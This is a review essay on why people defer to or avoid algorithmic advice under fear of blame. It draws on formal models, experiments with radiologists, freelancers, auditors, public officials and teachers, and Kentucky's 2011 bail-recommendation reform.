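*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a fuller model of the same problem. A designer decides when an algorithm will recommend a safe action, such as testing a patient, and when it will recommend a risky one, such as not testing. A decision-maker sees the recommendation, adds private information and chooses. The two agree on how bad each mistake is, except that the decision-maker feels an additional loss after a mistake that went against the recommendation. The recommended action is a reference point because the decision-maker compares a bad result with what would have happened if they had followed it. The additional loss corresponds to *a*(*O* − *F*) in the simple model, but McLaughlin and Spiess assume it is never negative, which excludes audiences who dislike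 reliance on the aid.

They prove that a larger additional loss makes people follow the recommendation at least as often, and that the results for the designer stay the same or get worse. In their simplest example, the person and the machine each see a number between 0 and 1, and the risky action turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends safety when its own number is above one half. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a person with no additional loss overrides a quarter of the safe recommendations and makes a mistake in 12.5% of the cases where the machine recommends safety. If going wrong against the recommendation is three times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the person overrides only an eighth of them, and the error rate rises to 15.6%. The additional errors come from cases in which the person didn't act on their own number, even though it pointed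 to the right answer.

The damage depends on how hard the decision is. A person who is certain of the answer can override without risking a mistake, but when the person is very uncertain, the additional loss from a mistaken override may determine their choice. If that loss is very large and the recommendation is based on much less information than the person has, giving it can be worse than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty for every override, even one that proves right. Under that penalty, a person may follow a recommendation they know to be wrong. They also point out that over-adherence can help when the decision-maker's priorities differ from the designer's. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, likewise concludes that recommendations may change the consequences of certain decisions for a bail judge.

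One remedy is to make the algorithm's recommendations less conservative. If doctors are afraid to override advice to test, the algorithm should give that advice less often, and recommend no test in some borderline cases where it would order one if it made the decision alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this only for small additional losses and under some technical assumptions. The remedy also puts the designer in the odd position of having to base recommendations partly on how afraid the doctors are.

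Their other proposal is to withhold advice when the algorithm's prediction is least certain. A "don't know" gives the doctor some information and, if no one can blame her for departing from it, leaves her free to use her own judgment. Hiding a narrow band of middling scores can improve decisions even where doctors otherwise see a full risk score. This is true although hiding scores removes information and could only harm doctors who had no fear of overriding the algorithm. The proposal depends on a missing score being neutral, but McLaughlin and Spiess concede that it might hint at high or low risk. A lawyer could also presumably ask why a doctor sent a patient home when even the algorithm's prediction was uncertain.

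*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment comparing several designs of this general kind. Its 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions. They knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, and whether the applicant was a good hire depended on both. Participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with an algorithm that always gave its best estimate, and 78.8% with a version that sometimes gave no advice.

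But the best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that made a recommendation every time. Its designers had fitted its advice to the applicants participants were unsure about and ignored engineering applicants, whom participants already knew to be good. Having the algorithm sometimes withhold a recommendation made no clear difference (80.1%). Advising participants on what they didn't know seems to have mattered more than withholding advice. Participants earned a bonus for being right and weren't accountable to anyone, so the experiment can't show whether withholding advice relieves a fear of blame.

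### Calculated and heuristic deference

The threshold describes a radiologist who orders the scan after weighing probabilities against penalties. Radiologists probably don't do this calculation, but they may behave roughly as if they had. A radiologist who uses the acceptability heuristic also orders the scan, but she agrees with the program because her department head likes it, without forming her own view of the image.

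The two accounts make different predictions when the evidence against the program gets stronger. If the warning sign is ten times as likely when the program is wrong as when it is right, instead of four times, the radiologist's probability that the program is right falls from 0.70 to about 0.19. That is below the threshold of 0.29, so a radiologist who calculates will override the program, while one who uses the heuristic will not, because her department head's opinion of the program hasn't changed. An experimenter could show participants signs of different strengths and see at what point, if any, they begin to override. Showing the signs, rather than making participants search for them, would also address the effort-saving explanation in *When Thinking Pays Off*.

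Another test is to change the penalties. The department head could keep praising the program but credibly promise not to hold a wrong override against anyone. His staff should then override more often if they were calculating, but carry on as before if they were using the heuristic, since they still know what he likes. A defender of the calculated account could reply that the department head's disappointment is itself a form of blame, but enough replies like this would make the account fit any result. Researchers therefore need to ask people how much blame they expect before observing what they do.

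Time pressure should weaken calculation and leave a heuristic intact. The 1989 opinion experiment fits neither account well. The people who shifted needed time to think, but they seem to have spent it on the other person's point of view rather than on penalties. Tetlock and colleagues also expected socially anxious participants to shift the most, which would make sense if fear of disapproval drove the shifts, but anxiety was almost unrelated to shifting. Their personality measures predicted little in general, though, so this is weak evidence against calculation.

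Tennis officials are hard to classify as calculating or acting from habit. They have only a moment to make a call, too little time to work out the penalty for each kind of mistake, yet their calls followed those penalties. They may have seen which mistakes led to arguments and formed a habit of avoiding them. Such a habit would look like calculation in familiar cases but lag behind when the penalties changed. The officials adjusted within a single match, so the lag can be short. If the department head announced new rules about blame, the speed of his staff's response might show whether they were calculating or acting from habit.

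Tetlock described to Beck "elastic-band" shifts, in which people return to their earlier view once the audience has gone. Such shifts would suggest calculation, because someone who used the heuristic may have no earlier view to return to.

### What the model leaves out

An audience can blame people only for mistakes it discovers. When a manager hires a poor worker, everyone can see it, but nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. The manager's visible mistake is therefore to override an algorithm that recommends rejection, or to follow one that recommends hiring. A manager who worries only about visible mistakes will defer to the algorithm's rejections and be warier of its recommendations to hire. To allow for this, the model can multiply *F* and *O* by the chance of discovery. Suppose that either mistake brings blame of 4 once discovered, but that the audience discovers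 only a quarter of the mistakes made by following. Then *F* is in effect 1, and at *a* = 1 the threshold is again 0.29, even though the audience has no preference for the aid.

Unseen errors are also hard for researchers to study. Almog and colleagues could measure officials' mistakes because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed whether or not a player challenged the call. Nobody has a comparable record of whether it was a mistake to reject an applicant or keep a defendant in jail.

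**Credit for correct overrides.** So far the audience has only punished. If it also gives credit *C* for overriding the aid and being right, the threshold becomes (*L* + *a*(*F* + *C*)) / (2*L* + *a*(*F* + *O* + *C*)). With blame of 1 and 4, credit of 3 brings the threshold at *a* = 1 back up to 0.50. An employer could therefore in principle cancel the asymmetry without reducing any punishment. But correct overrides often go unnoticed, because no one has a reason to open the file of a patient who was sent home healthy and stayed healthy.

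**Guilt.** A person may feel worse about a mistake they made against advice even if nobody else knows of it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion alone can produce the additional loss in their model. Suppose people weigh losses relative to the recommended action twice as heavily as gains, and wrongly following the aid does as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. They will then follow the aid whenever they think it has more than a one-third chance of being right. Guilt could also make people less likely to follow an aid, as with a doctor who can't forgive herself for ignoring her own judgment. Either effect would persist with nobody watching, whereas defensive deference would disappear.

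The model treats *F* and *O* as fixed penalties, but a department head also forms an opinion of his staff from what they do. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, 2025) models an expert whose clients always accept safe advice and accept risky advice more readily from experts with good reputations. Clients revise their opinion of the expert after seeing the outcome. Under certain conditions, a better reputation makes the expert demand stronger evidence before recommending a risk. This suggests that senior staff might be more defensive than juniors, who have less to lose. Whether they would also defer more to the aid depends on what it recommends, since a cautious expert will override a recommendation to take the risk.

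An evaluator may even treat agreement with the aid as a sign of weakness. In a model by Li, Li and colleagues (*Attribution and Persuasion*, 2024), a person and an AI disagree either because the AI detected something the person overlooked, or because they interpret the same evidence differently. A radiologist's admission that she overlooked a spot needn't reflect on her judgment, but deferring to the program about what the spot means suggests that it reads images better than she does. Highly skilled people trust their own interpretation, so less skilled people imitate them and reject the AI's advice even when it is correct. In the model, following the aid can damage a person's reputation even when the aid is right, which *F* can't represent because it applies only after a mistake.

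Li and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's reasons. If the AI gives no explanation, it may always have detected something the radiologist missed, so agreeing with it is less embarrassing. Letting people consult the AI privately would also help, since evaluators could not then tell who had deferred to it. But private use would leave a defensive radiologist without protection from blame, because she can't point to a recommendation that nobody knows she received.

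## Experiments in which evaluators can see the advice

Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that an AI's results would stay on file and in another that they would not. The radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice slightly more often when told it would stay on file. In a much larger experiment, though, online workers followed mostly accurate advice less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

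### Radiologists and results kept on file

Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each image whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three they thought they were trying out different AI programs, but one of the researchers had labeled every image "normal" or "abnormal", and the labels were the same each time. The researcher had made 12 of the labels wrong, marking eight patients without cancer "abnormal" and four with cancer "normal". In the last session, the results were going to stay on file and a box also marked the suspicious area on each "abnormal" image.

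The table shows how often the radiologists decided wrongly on the 12 falsified images.

| Session | Needless scans (8 images) | Missed cancers (4 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Keeping the results rather than deleting them raised needless scans by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03) and missed cancers by 6.3 points (p = 0.13), though the increase in missed cancers could easily be due to chance. The labels had a much larger effect. Even when the results were going to be deleted, needless scans were 29 points more common than in the first session, so fear of a permanent record can explain only a small part of the radiologists' deference.

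If a permanent record had only made the radiologists more afraid of missing a tumour, they should have ordered more scans on images marked "normal" as well, and missed fewer cancers. They missed slightly more, which is what we would expect if they found agreeing with the advice easiest to defend.

The experiment is too small to settle much. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five of the six radiologists, because the sixth doubted the cover story and had not noticed whether the results would be kept. Five people reading eight images make 40 decisions, so the difference in needless scans comes to about two decisions. Three of the five did the "kept" session first and two did the "deleted" session first, so practice may have had some effect. All six radiologists also co-wrote the paper, although they learned the experiment's real purpose only afterwards.

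Nobody could sue over a tumour missed in the experiment, and Bernstein and colleagues regard the lack of real consequences as the study's main limitation. A real patient's file would presumably worry radiologists more. In every session, the radiologists also believed that two of the researchers would compare their performance with that of their colleagues. Holding them accountable throughout helps to isolate the effect of the record, but it may also have weakened that effect. The experimenter read each AI result aloud and wrote down the radiologist's answer, so at least one person witnessed every disagreement, even when the result would not be kept on file.

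Bernstein and colleagues did not ask the radiologists whether they expected less blame for agreeing with a recorded result. Mock-juror studies have tested this legal assumption more directly. The radiologists may instead have followed the program more because they trusted it more, taking the decision to keep its results as a sign that it was good.

### Online workers and a visible switching rate

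For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice they saw an AI's answer, which they knew to be right 85% of the time, and could keep their own answer or switch. The job paid $10, and the employer planned to invite 30% of the workers back at double the pay, guided by an HR specialist's scores. The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

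Workers switched on 30.5% of images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Every worker knew that the specialist could see their accuracy and was officially looking for people who would do the same job accurately with the same AI's help. They still gave up some accuracy to seem less reliant on the AI.

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which advice to reject. Visibility reduced the gain from having the AI about as much as rejecting some of the advice at random would have. When Almog simulated cancelling a random 14% of switches by workers whose switching was private, their average gain fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switching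 was visible.

Almog's experiment provides much stronger evidence than the radiology experiment. Almog randomly assigned many more people, preregistered the hypotheses and offered a real prospect of further work. But wrongly labeling an image "bicycle" harms nobody, and the specialist saw only overall percentages, so workers did not have to worry about being questioned on a particular image.

Almog tested what the workers feared by letting them choose whether their public feedback on Upwork would say that they worked hard, that they were skilled, or that they had confidence in their own judgment. Among workers told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of the other workers, whose switching was private. Almog concludes that workers fear that relying on AI makes them look unsure of their own judgment.

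These workers also read in their instructions that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the right compliment could help. The test therefore shows which compliment people choose once someone has raised the worry, but it is weaker evidence of whether they already had it. Hard work remained the most popular choice in both groups. A later questionnaire gives the conclusion some further support, since workers ranked confidence in their own judgment as the least important of the three traits to signal in general but the most important in work with AI.

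Almog also tried to reassure half of the workers whose switching was visible by telling them that the HR specialist already knew that all the candidates had good records on Upwork. This did not help, as they switched 4.6 percentage points less often than workers whose switching was private, while the other half switched 4.0 points less often. Some who got the message explained that the specialist would now expect more of them, so they had used the AI less to live up to that. Telling workers that the specialist approved of following the AI might have been more reassuring than a message about their quality.

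The workers' fear was probably realistic. Almog invited some of the workers back and asked 93 to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing a worker's accuracy and switching rate. Evaluators were more likely to be partnered with someone they had scored highly, and they earned more if their partner did well in the next round. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while each additional point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores clearly depended on switching, 69 gave lower scores to workers who switched more.

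Some of this penalty may have been reasonable. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more answers right alone, which an evaluator might take as a sign of ability. But the next round included the same kind of AI help, so the ability to use it well was also valuable. The evaluators had also just worked for an employer who showed switching rates to an HR specialist, which may have suggested that the rates mattered.

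Almog gives a formula for how such a penalty should affect workers. Let *κ* be the probability that the AI is right, and let *λ* be the penalty for one more switch divided by the reward for one more correct answer. A worker who wants the highest score should switch when their confidence in their own answer is at or below *κ* − *λ*. With no penalty, the cut-off is 0.85, which also gives the highest accuracy. With the returning workers' penalty of 0.36, it drops to 0.49, so the worker should keep any answer they are more than 49% sure of. This has the same effect as a higher deference threshold. If the evaluator rewards reliance instead, *λ* is negative and the cut-off rises above 0.85. Accuracy falls then too, because workers give up answers that are more likely to be right than the AI's.

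### Embarrassment without a penalty

The HR specialist could affect workers' earnings, but people also used AI less when the person reviewing them could not reward or penalize them. Almog's companion study, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, used the same kind of task with 220 participants from the research recruitment site Prolific. All knew that they would join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to compare their use of the AI with the average. That half relied on the AI less and was less accurate than the other half, and both differences were roughly the same size as among the Upwork workers.

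Before the call, 42 of the 110 participants who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. This makes embarrassment a likely cause, so some of the behaviour in the Upwork experiment may have had little to do with the offer of more work. Staff might therefore still avoid an aid when others are watching, even if their employer promised never to punish anyone for relying on it.

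In the companion study, the fall in reliance came almost entirely from participants who were not white. The Upwork experiment found no such difference, and the analysis was exploratory, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that many evaluators look down on visible AI use. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians judged colleagues who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills, and one by Reif and colleagues that found penalties for AI users at work. But in an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, auditors proposed changes to the value of a company's patent. Managers whose companies used AI came nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when an AI system had produced it than when a human had.

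The companion study also discusses work by Grimon and Mills on child protection staff, who decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm in team meetings, and their decisions improved. Almog suggests that the encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using the algorithm. However, the staff also received training on information they had that the algorithm lacked, and this training could explain the improvement equally well.

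### Records of disagreement and records of dependence

One mechanism can explain the behaviour of both the radiologists and the Upwork workers. Someone who opens a patient's file can see the program's result next to the radiologist's decision. If the radiologist agreed with the program, that person cannot tell whether she would have reached the same decision alone. Agreeing therefore does not lower that person's opinion of her, but if she disagrees and the patient turns out to be ill, she has a decision to explain.

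The HR specialist saw only the percentage of images on which a worker had switched from their first answer to the AI's, not the AI's answers themselves. A worker who ignored the AI completely would have had a switching rate of zero, with no record of any disagreement. Each switch counted as dependence on the AI, even if it corrected a mistake.

In both experiments, people did less of whatever the evaluator could hold against them. In the blame model, the file raises *O*, the blame for wrongly overriding the program. The switching rate makes following the AI harmful to a person's reputation even when the AI is right, as in Li and colleagues' reputation model.

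If this explanation is right, changing what the evaluator sees should weaken or reverse the results. If the HR specialist could see the AI's answer and the worker's final answer for every image, but not the worker's first answer, workers should switch more often. The specialist would see when they disagreed with the AI, but not when they switched to agree with it. If a hospital made radiologists record a reading before the program displayed its result, a radiologist who changed her mind would look dependent on the program. Keeping the program's results on file should then increase deference less, or even reduce it. Neither experiment included such a condition.

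The explanation fits both experiments, but they differ in too many ways to establish it. Radiologists checked images for possible cancers in one, while freelancers looked at blurred images of bicycles in the other. The radiologists could see the AI's label beside the image from the start, but the freelancers saw the AI's answer only after choosing their own. Because people tend to defend a position they have committed to, the order alone might have made the two groups respond differently to the advice.

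### What auditors have to justify

Auditors have several evaluators. A partner in their firm reviews their judgments, the client's managers dispute them, and official inspectors may examine the file later. Experiments in auditing also come closer to varying what participants are accountable for.

Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, compared people who had to justify every decision, only decisions that departed from an aid, or none. Having to justify every decision improved performance when people had no aid. When they had one, this requirement did not improve their performance or increase their agreement with the aid. Having to justify only disagreement increased agreement in all conditions.

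This is probably the best evidence in this literature that the wording of a justification rule can produce deference. Both groups had to explain overriding the aid, but only one could avoid explaining by agreeing with it, and the rule increased agreement only in that group. People learn from such a rule which decision their organisation treats as normal. However, the rule also makes overriding more work, so people may agree with the aid to avoid writing a paragraph rather than to avoid blame. Asking some people to write the same paragraph, knowing that nobody will read it, would help separate the two motives.

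Jones and colleagues found partial support for the idea that people perform better under a rule that makes them justify only disagreement with an aid than when they have to justify every decision. They recommend the rule as an easy way to give an aid more influence. That makes sense where the aid is usually better than the people using it, but more agreement doesn't show that people have become better at recognising its mistakes.

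Aghazadeh and colleagues put less direct pressure on participants to justify a decision. Participants estimated the value of a house, received a second estimate from an algorithm or an estate agent, and could then revise their own. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell the house. Others had to report it on a loan application, where they could expect closer scrutiny. When participants did not know how accurate the adviser was, they gave the algorithm more weight if they were reporting the figure than if they were deciding whether to sell.

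Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this result. They suspect that people who expect scrutiny want to look objective and think of algorithms as objective. A further experiment supports this explanation. Participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate. This resembles defensive deference, because people seem to choose the source of advice they expect their audience to respect. But applying for a loan differs from selling a house in other ways too, and no participant faced an actual evaluator.

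The effect was weaker when participants knew that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. Knowing the rate increased their reliance on the human agent in both situations, but had less effect on their reliance on the algorithm when they were reporting a figure. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people under scrutiny look harder for flaws and are less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes. If so, using an aid may protect people well from blame only until everyone knows its error rate.

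Auditors worry that inspectors will question evidence from data analytics, according to *Enhancing Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk* (Cao, Duh and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's experiment with auditors from the four largest firms, a high risk of inspection reduced reliance on analytics among those prompted to think of ability as fixed, but increased it among those prompted to think that people can improve their abilities.

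The simple blame model does not explain this result well, because both groups faced the same inspectors. The prompts may have changed how much blame the auditors expected, or how much they minded it, so knowing what an audience is likely to criticise may not be enough to predict how people respond. A short prompt may have little lasting effect on people who face inspections every year.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had overvalued part of its business. The case materials contained deliberate errors that made the value too high. The researchers told some auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and told others that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either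 more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

Auditors whose partner wanted less scepticism gave more weight to evidence for the client's figure if they thought the tool was sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's supposed quality made no difference. The researchers attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. Alternatively, an impressive tool may have made a convenient conclusion easier to defend. But the partner had a preference only about the conclusion, not about whether to follow the tool, so the auditors were deferring to the partner rather than to an aid.

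Auditors sometimes rely on AI less than on people. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, especially if the client had used fairly objective inputs. Commerford and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. Auditors might also expect clients to argue harder against a machine's figure, although the Wisconsin experiment suggests that clients who use AI themselves would not.

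### Public officials and the public

Work in public administration gives less support to the idea that people defer to algorithms in particular. In the Dutch studies reported in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. Among 904 participants in one study, people were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants.

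The civil servants took the survey shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Officials may have learned from the scandal how the public would judge them for following such advice. But civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the scandal was responsible.

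Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, planned a more direct test, which repeated the earlier design but made a randomly chosen group of participants accountable before they decided. They expected this to reduce selective adherence. Their conference abstract describes the design but reports no results. To test for defensive deference, researchers would also have to tell some participants that their evaluators favoured the algorithm.

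In two preregistered experiments with three representative American samples, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked members of the public to evaluate a court decision in which the judge either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. The results did not support the predicted patterns of blame in either case. This counts against the assumption that the public blames officials more for overriding an algorithm, at least in court. Defensive deference depends on the blame officials expect, so it could still occur, but one would then have to explain why officials had misjudged the public.

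### Explanations that need no audience

People can follow wrong advice even when they have no evaluator to fear. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed a wrong grade that supposedly came from either another teacher or an AI system. The teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it, but they corrected lenient grades at similar rates whatever the source. The researchers suggest that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The experiment did not vary whether anyone would review the teachers' corrections, so ordinary trust is enough to explain the result.

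The teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A supervisor who saw only their corrections might suspect them of deferring to the AI to protect themselves, but they may just have thought highly of it.

People can also be reluctant to use AI for private reasons. Gies College of Business (2026) and the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describe experiments in which auditors wrote about their weakest or strongest professional skills before judging a client's estimate. All received the same advice from a specialist, whose reliance on AI varied. Many auditors counted data analytics among their weakest skills, and the researchers suggest that reminders of this can make AI seem threatening. An auditor who feels threatened in this way might avoid AI even if nobody else would know.

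No single attitude to algorithms would explain how both the teachers and the auditors behaved. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) likewise finds that simple accounts of algorithm aversion do not fit the evidence.

Higher stakes are another possible explanation, since people who expect an evaluation usually have more to lose. Haduong and Smith (2024) cited earlier work by Ashton on responsibility and tested the effect of money and time limits in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, received AI advice that was wrong on half of the reviews, and could then change their answers. Every condition paid a $0.50 bonus for a correct answer. In one condition, participants also lost $0.80 for a wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within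 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

People who risked losing money were about 6% less likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice without an explanation, and about 8% less likely when the AI gave a written explanation. But in an analysis of all the conditions, pressure did not reliably predict either keeping correct answers or switching to correct advice. It did predict overall accuracy, which was lower under time pressure.

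In the blame model, an equal penalty for both kinds of mistake should encourage checking. Haduong and Smith found no sign of this, but people can identify fake reviews only slightly better than chance, so checking could not have helped much. The experiment did not give participants an audience or penalize one kind of mistake more than the other, so its results are evidence about money and time, and only indirectly about accountability. The same is true of the experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off*, in which changing the incentives of 180 participants reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

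Some people may also be more inclined than others to let someone else decide, a tendency psychologists call buckpassing. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, measured it with a questionnaire before and after 810 volunteers sorted facts about food from myths. The volunteers could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer. High scorers looked at it for 33% of the statements and low scorers for 25%. High scorers also spent less time on its explanations and reported relying on it more.

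These are correlations with a personality measure, and the link between buckpassing and looking at ChatGPT's answer weakened once Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education and similar factors. All the volunteers imagined preparing a pamphlet for the same manager, so the study can't show how accountability affects reliance. Buckpassing also doesn't necessarily mean avoiding blame, since one item in the questionnaire is a preference for letting better-informed people decide, which can be sensible.

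People may also want to share responsibility for their own peace of mind. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, 806 participants saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and this influenced which they chose for medical and financial decisions. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* also found that when a decision-maker followed advice, more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI. The difference was tiny, but someone who wants to feel less responsible may have a reason to prefer a human adviser, even if an AI protects them from punishment just as well.

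### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the evaluator's preference, the visibility of the advice and the correctness of the advice together. Jones and colleagues changed what people had to justify, and Almog changed what the evaluator could see, but neither told participants that the evaluator wanted them to follow the aid. The auditors' partner had a known preference, but it concerned the conclusion, not whether to follow the aid. A trial registered by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, will come closer. About 400 people will forecast product demand with an AI's help, and the trial will vary whether they or a separate team answer for the AI's errors. A further experiment, also with about 400 people, will separately vary blame, monitoring and the right to challenge the AI. But the registered design does not include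 an evaluator who favours following the AI or one who dislikes it.

An experiment on defensive deference could tell half of the participants that their evaluator likes people to follow the aid, and the other half that the evaluator prefers independent judgment. Each half would be divided into three groups. In the first group, the evaluator would not see the advice. In the second, the evaluator would see the advice beside each participant's final decision. In the third, the evaluator would see how often each participant had changed their mind to agree with the advice. All participants would receive both correct and incorrect advice.

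Experiments need to hide the advice from some evaluators to distinguish self-protection from trust. A radiologist who learns that the department head evaluating her likes a program may follow it more often because his opinion is some reason to think it works. That effect should appear whether or not he can see the program's advice. If she is protecting herself, his opinion should affect her decisions only when he can see the advice.

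Varying whether the advice is correct would distinguish fear of blame from more careful checking. People who check more carefully because someone is watching should follow more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice. People who fear blame should follow more of both or less of both. The table lists each explanation's predictions.

| Explanation | Evaluator's preference, advice hidden | Evaluator's preference, advice visible | Effect on right and wrong advice |
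|---|---|---|---|
| People fear blame | No effect | People do what the evaluator prefers | Same direction for both |
| People treat the preference as evidence about the aid | People do what the evaluator prefers | Same effect as when hidden | Same direction for both |
| People take more care when watched | No effect | Little effect | More right advice followed, less wrong advice |

Varying which record the evaluator sees would test the explanation for the conflicting results from the radiologists and the Upwork workers. If the evaluator likes the aid, participants should defer most when every disagreement is visible. If the evaluator prefers independent judgment, they should defer least when every change of mind is visible. If both records had the same effect, the conflict would need another explanation.

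Two preferences and three levels of visibility make six groups. With about 150 people in each, as in Almog's Upwork experiment, the study would need about 900 participants, and probably more to detect whether the effect of one factor depends on the other. Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists, and Gies College of Business reports that recruiting auditors took a major effort. Researchers would therefore probably have to begin with online workers, who have much less to lose from a wrong decision than doctors do.

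## Bail judges and recommendations that give cover

Many American judges can lose an election over a wrong decision, a risk that participants in those experiments did not face. After an arrest, a judge takes only minutes to decide on what conditions the defendant may leave jail before trial. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, newspapers and political opponents can name the judge responsible. A needless detention attracts far less attention, because nobody can know what the defendant would have done if released.

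Many courts give bail judges a score predicting how likely the defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. In 2011 Kentucky added a recommendation to its score without changing how officials calculated the score. This lets researchers study whether a recommendation changes decisions when judges already had access to the prediction behind it.

### The Kentucky reform

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed each defendant and filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge then decided whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail.

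On June 8, 2011, a state law known as House Bill 463 began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

The law recommended release without money bail in cases that scored low or moderate, about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of all cases. Albright points out that recommending release only for scores below 4, rather than below 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but legislators chose the cutoff, and they wanted fewer people in jail.

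### Information or a cheaper mistake

Albright compares two theories of why such a recommendation might matter. If it only informs judges, it should have no effect in Kentucky, because judges already knew the defendant's risk level, and "release without money bail" meant only that the risk was low or moderate. If it also reduces the blame judges face when a release goes wrong, they should release more low- and moderate-risk defendants and treat high-risk ones as before.

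Her model of the judge resembles the deference threshold, but with the costs coming entirely from damage to the judge's reputation. Let *m* be the probability that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and *M* the blame the judge then faces. Let *d* be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of that detention. If a defendant posts money bail and then misbehaves, the judge pays nothing, because having been strict looks correct. The judge therefore requires money bail when *mM* is greater than *dD*, or:

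*m* > *dD*/*M*

Suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that a judge gives a weight of 1 to each detention and 10 to the blame for each case of misconduct after release without money bail. The judge will require money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the cut-off rises to 10%. The judge then releases more people, even though their estimate of each defendant's risk hasn't changed.

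### Two comparisons

Albright tested the theories on initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She describes about 131,000 cases, although she lists 142,466 in her main regressions. She left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of people reaching a judge for those offences would have changed anyway.

A differences-in-differences comparison takes the change in low- and moderate-risk cases from before to after the law and subtracts the change in high-risk cases over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone. Release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points, or roughly half, from a starting rate of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

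The other comparison uses only cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation for release. Defendants just below the line were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges were also told that one defendant was "moderate" and the other "high", and because defendants just above the line more often had a prior felony conviction. Albright subtracts this earlier gap, a method called differences-in-discontinuities, and attributes the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation.

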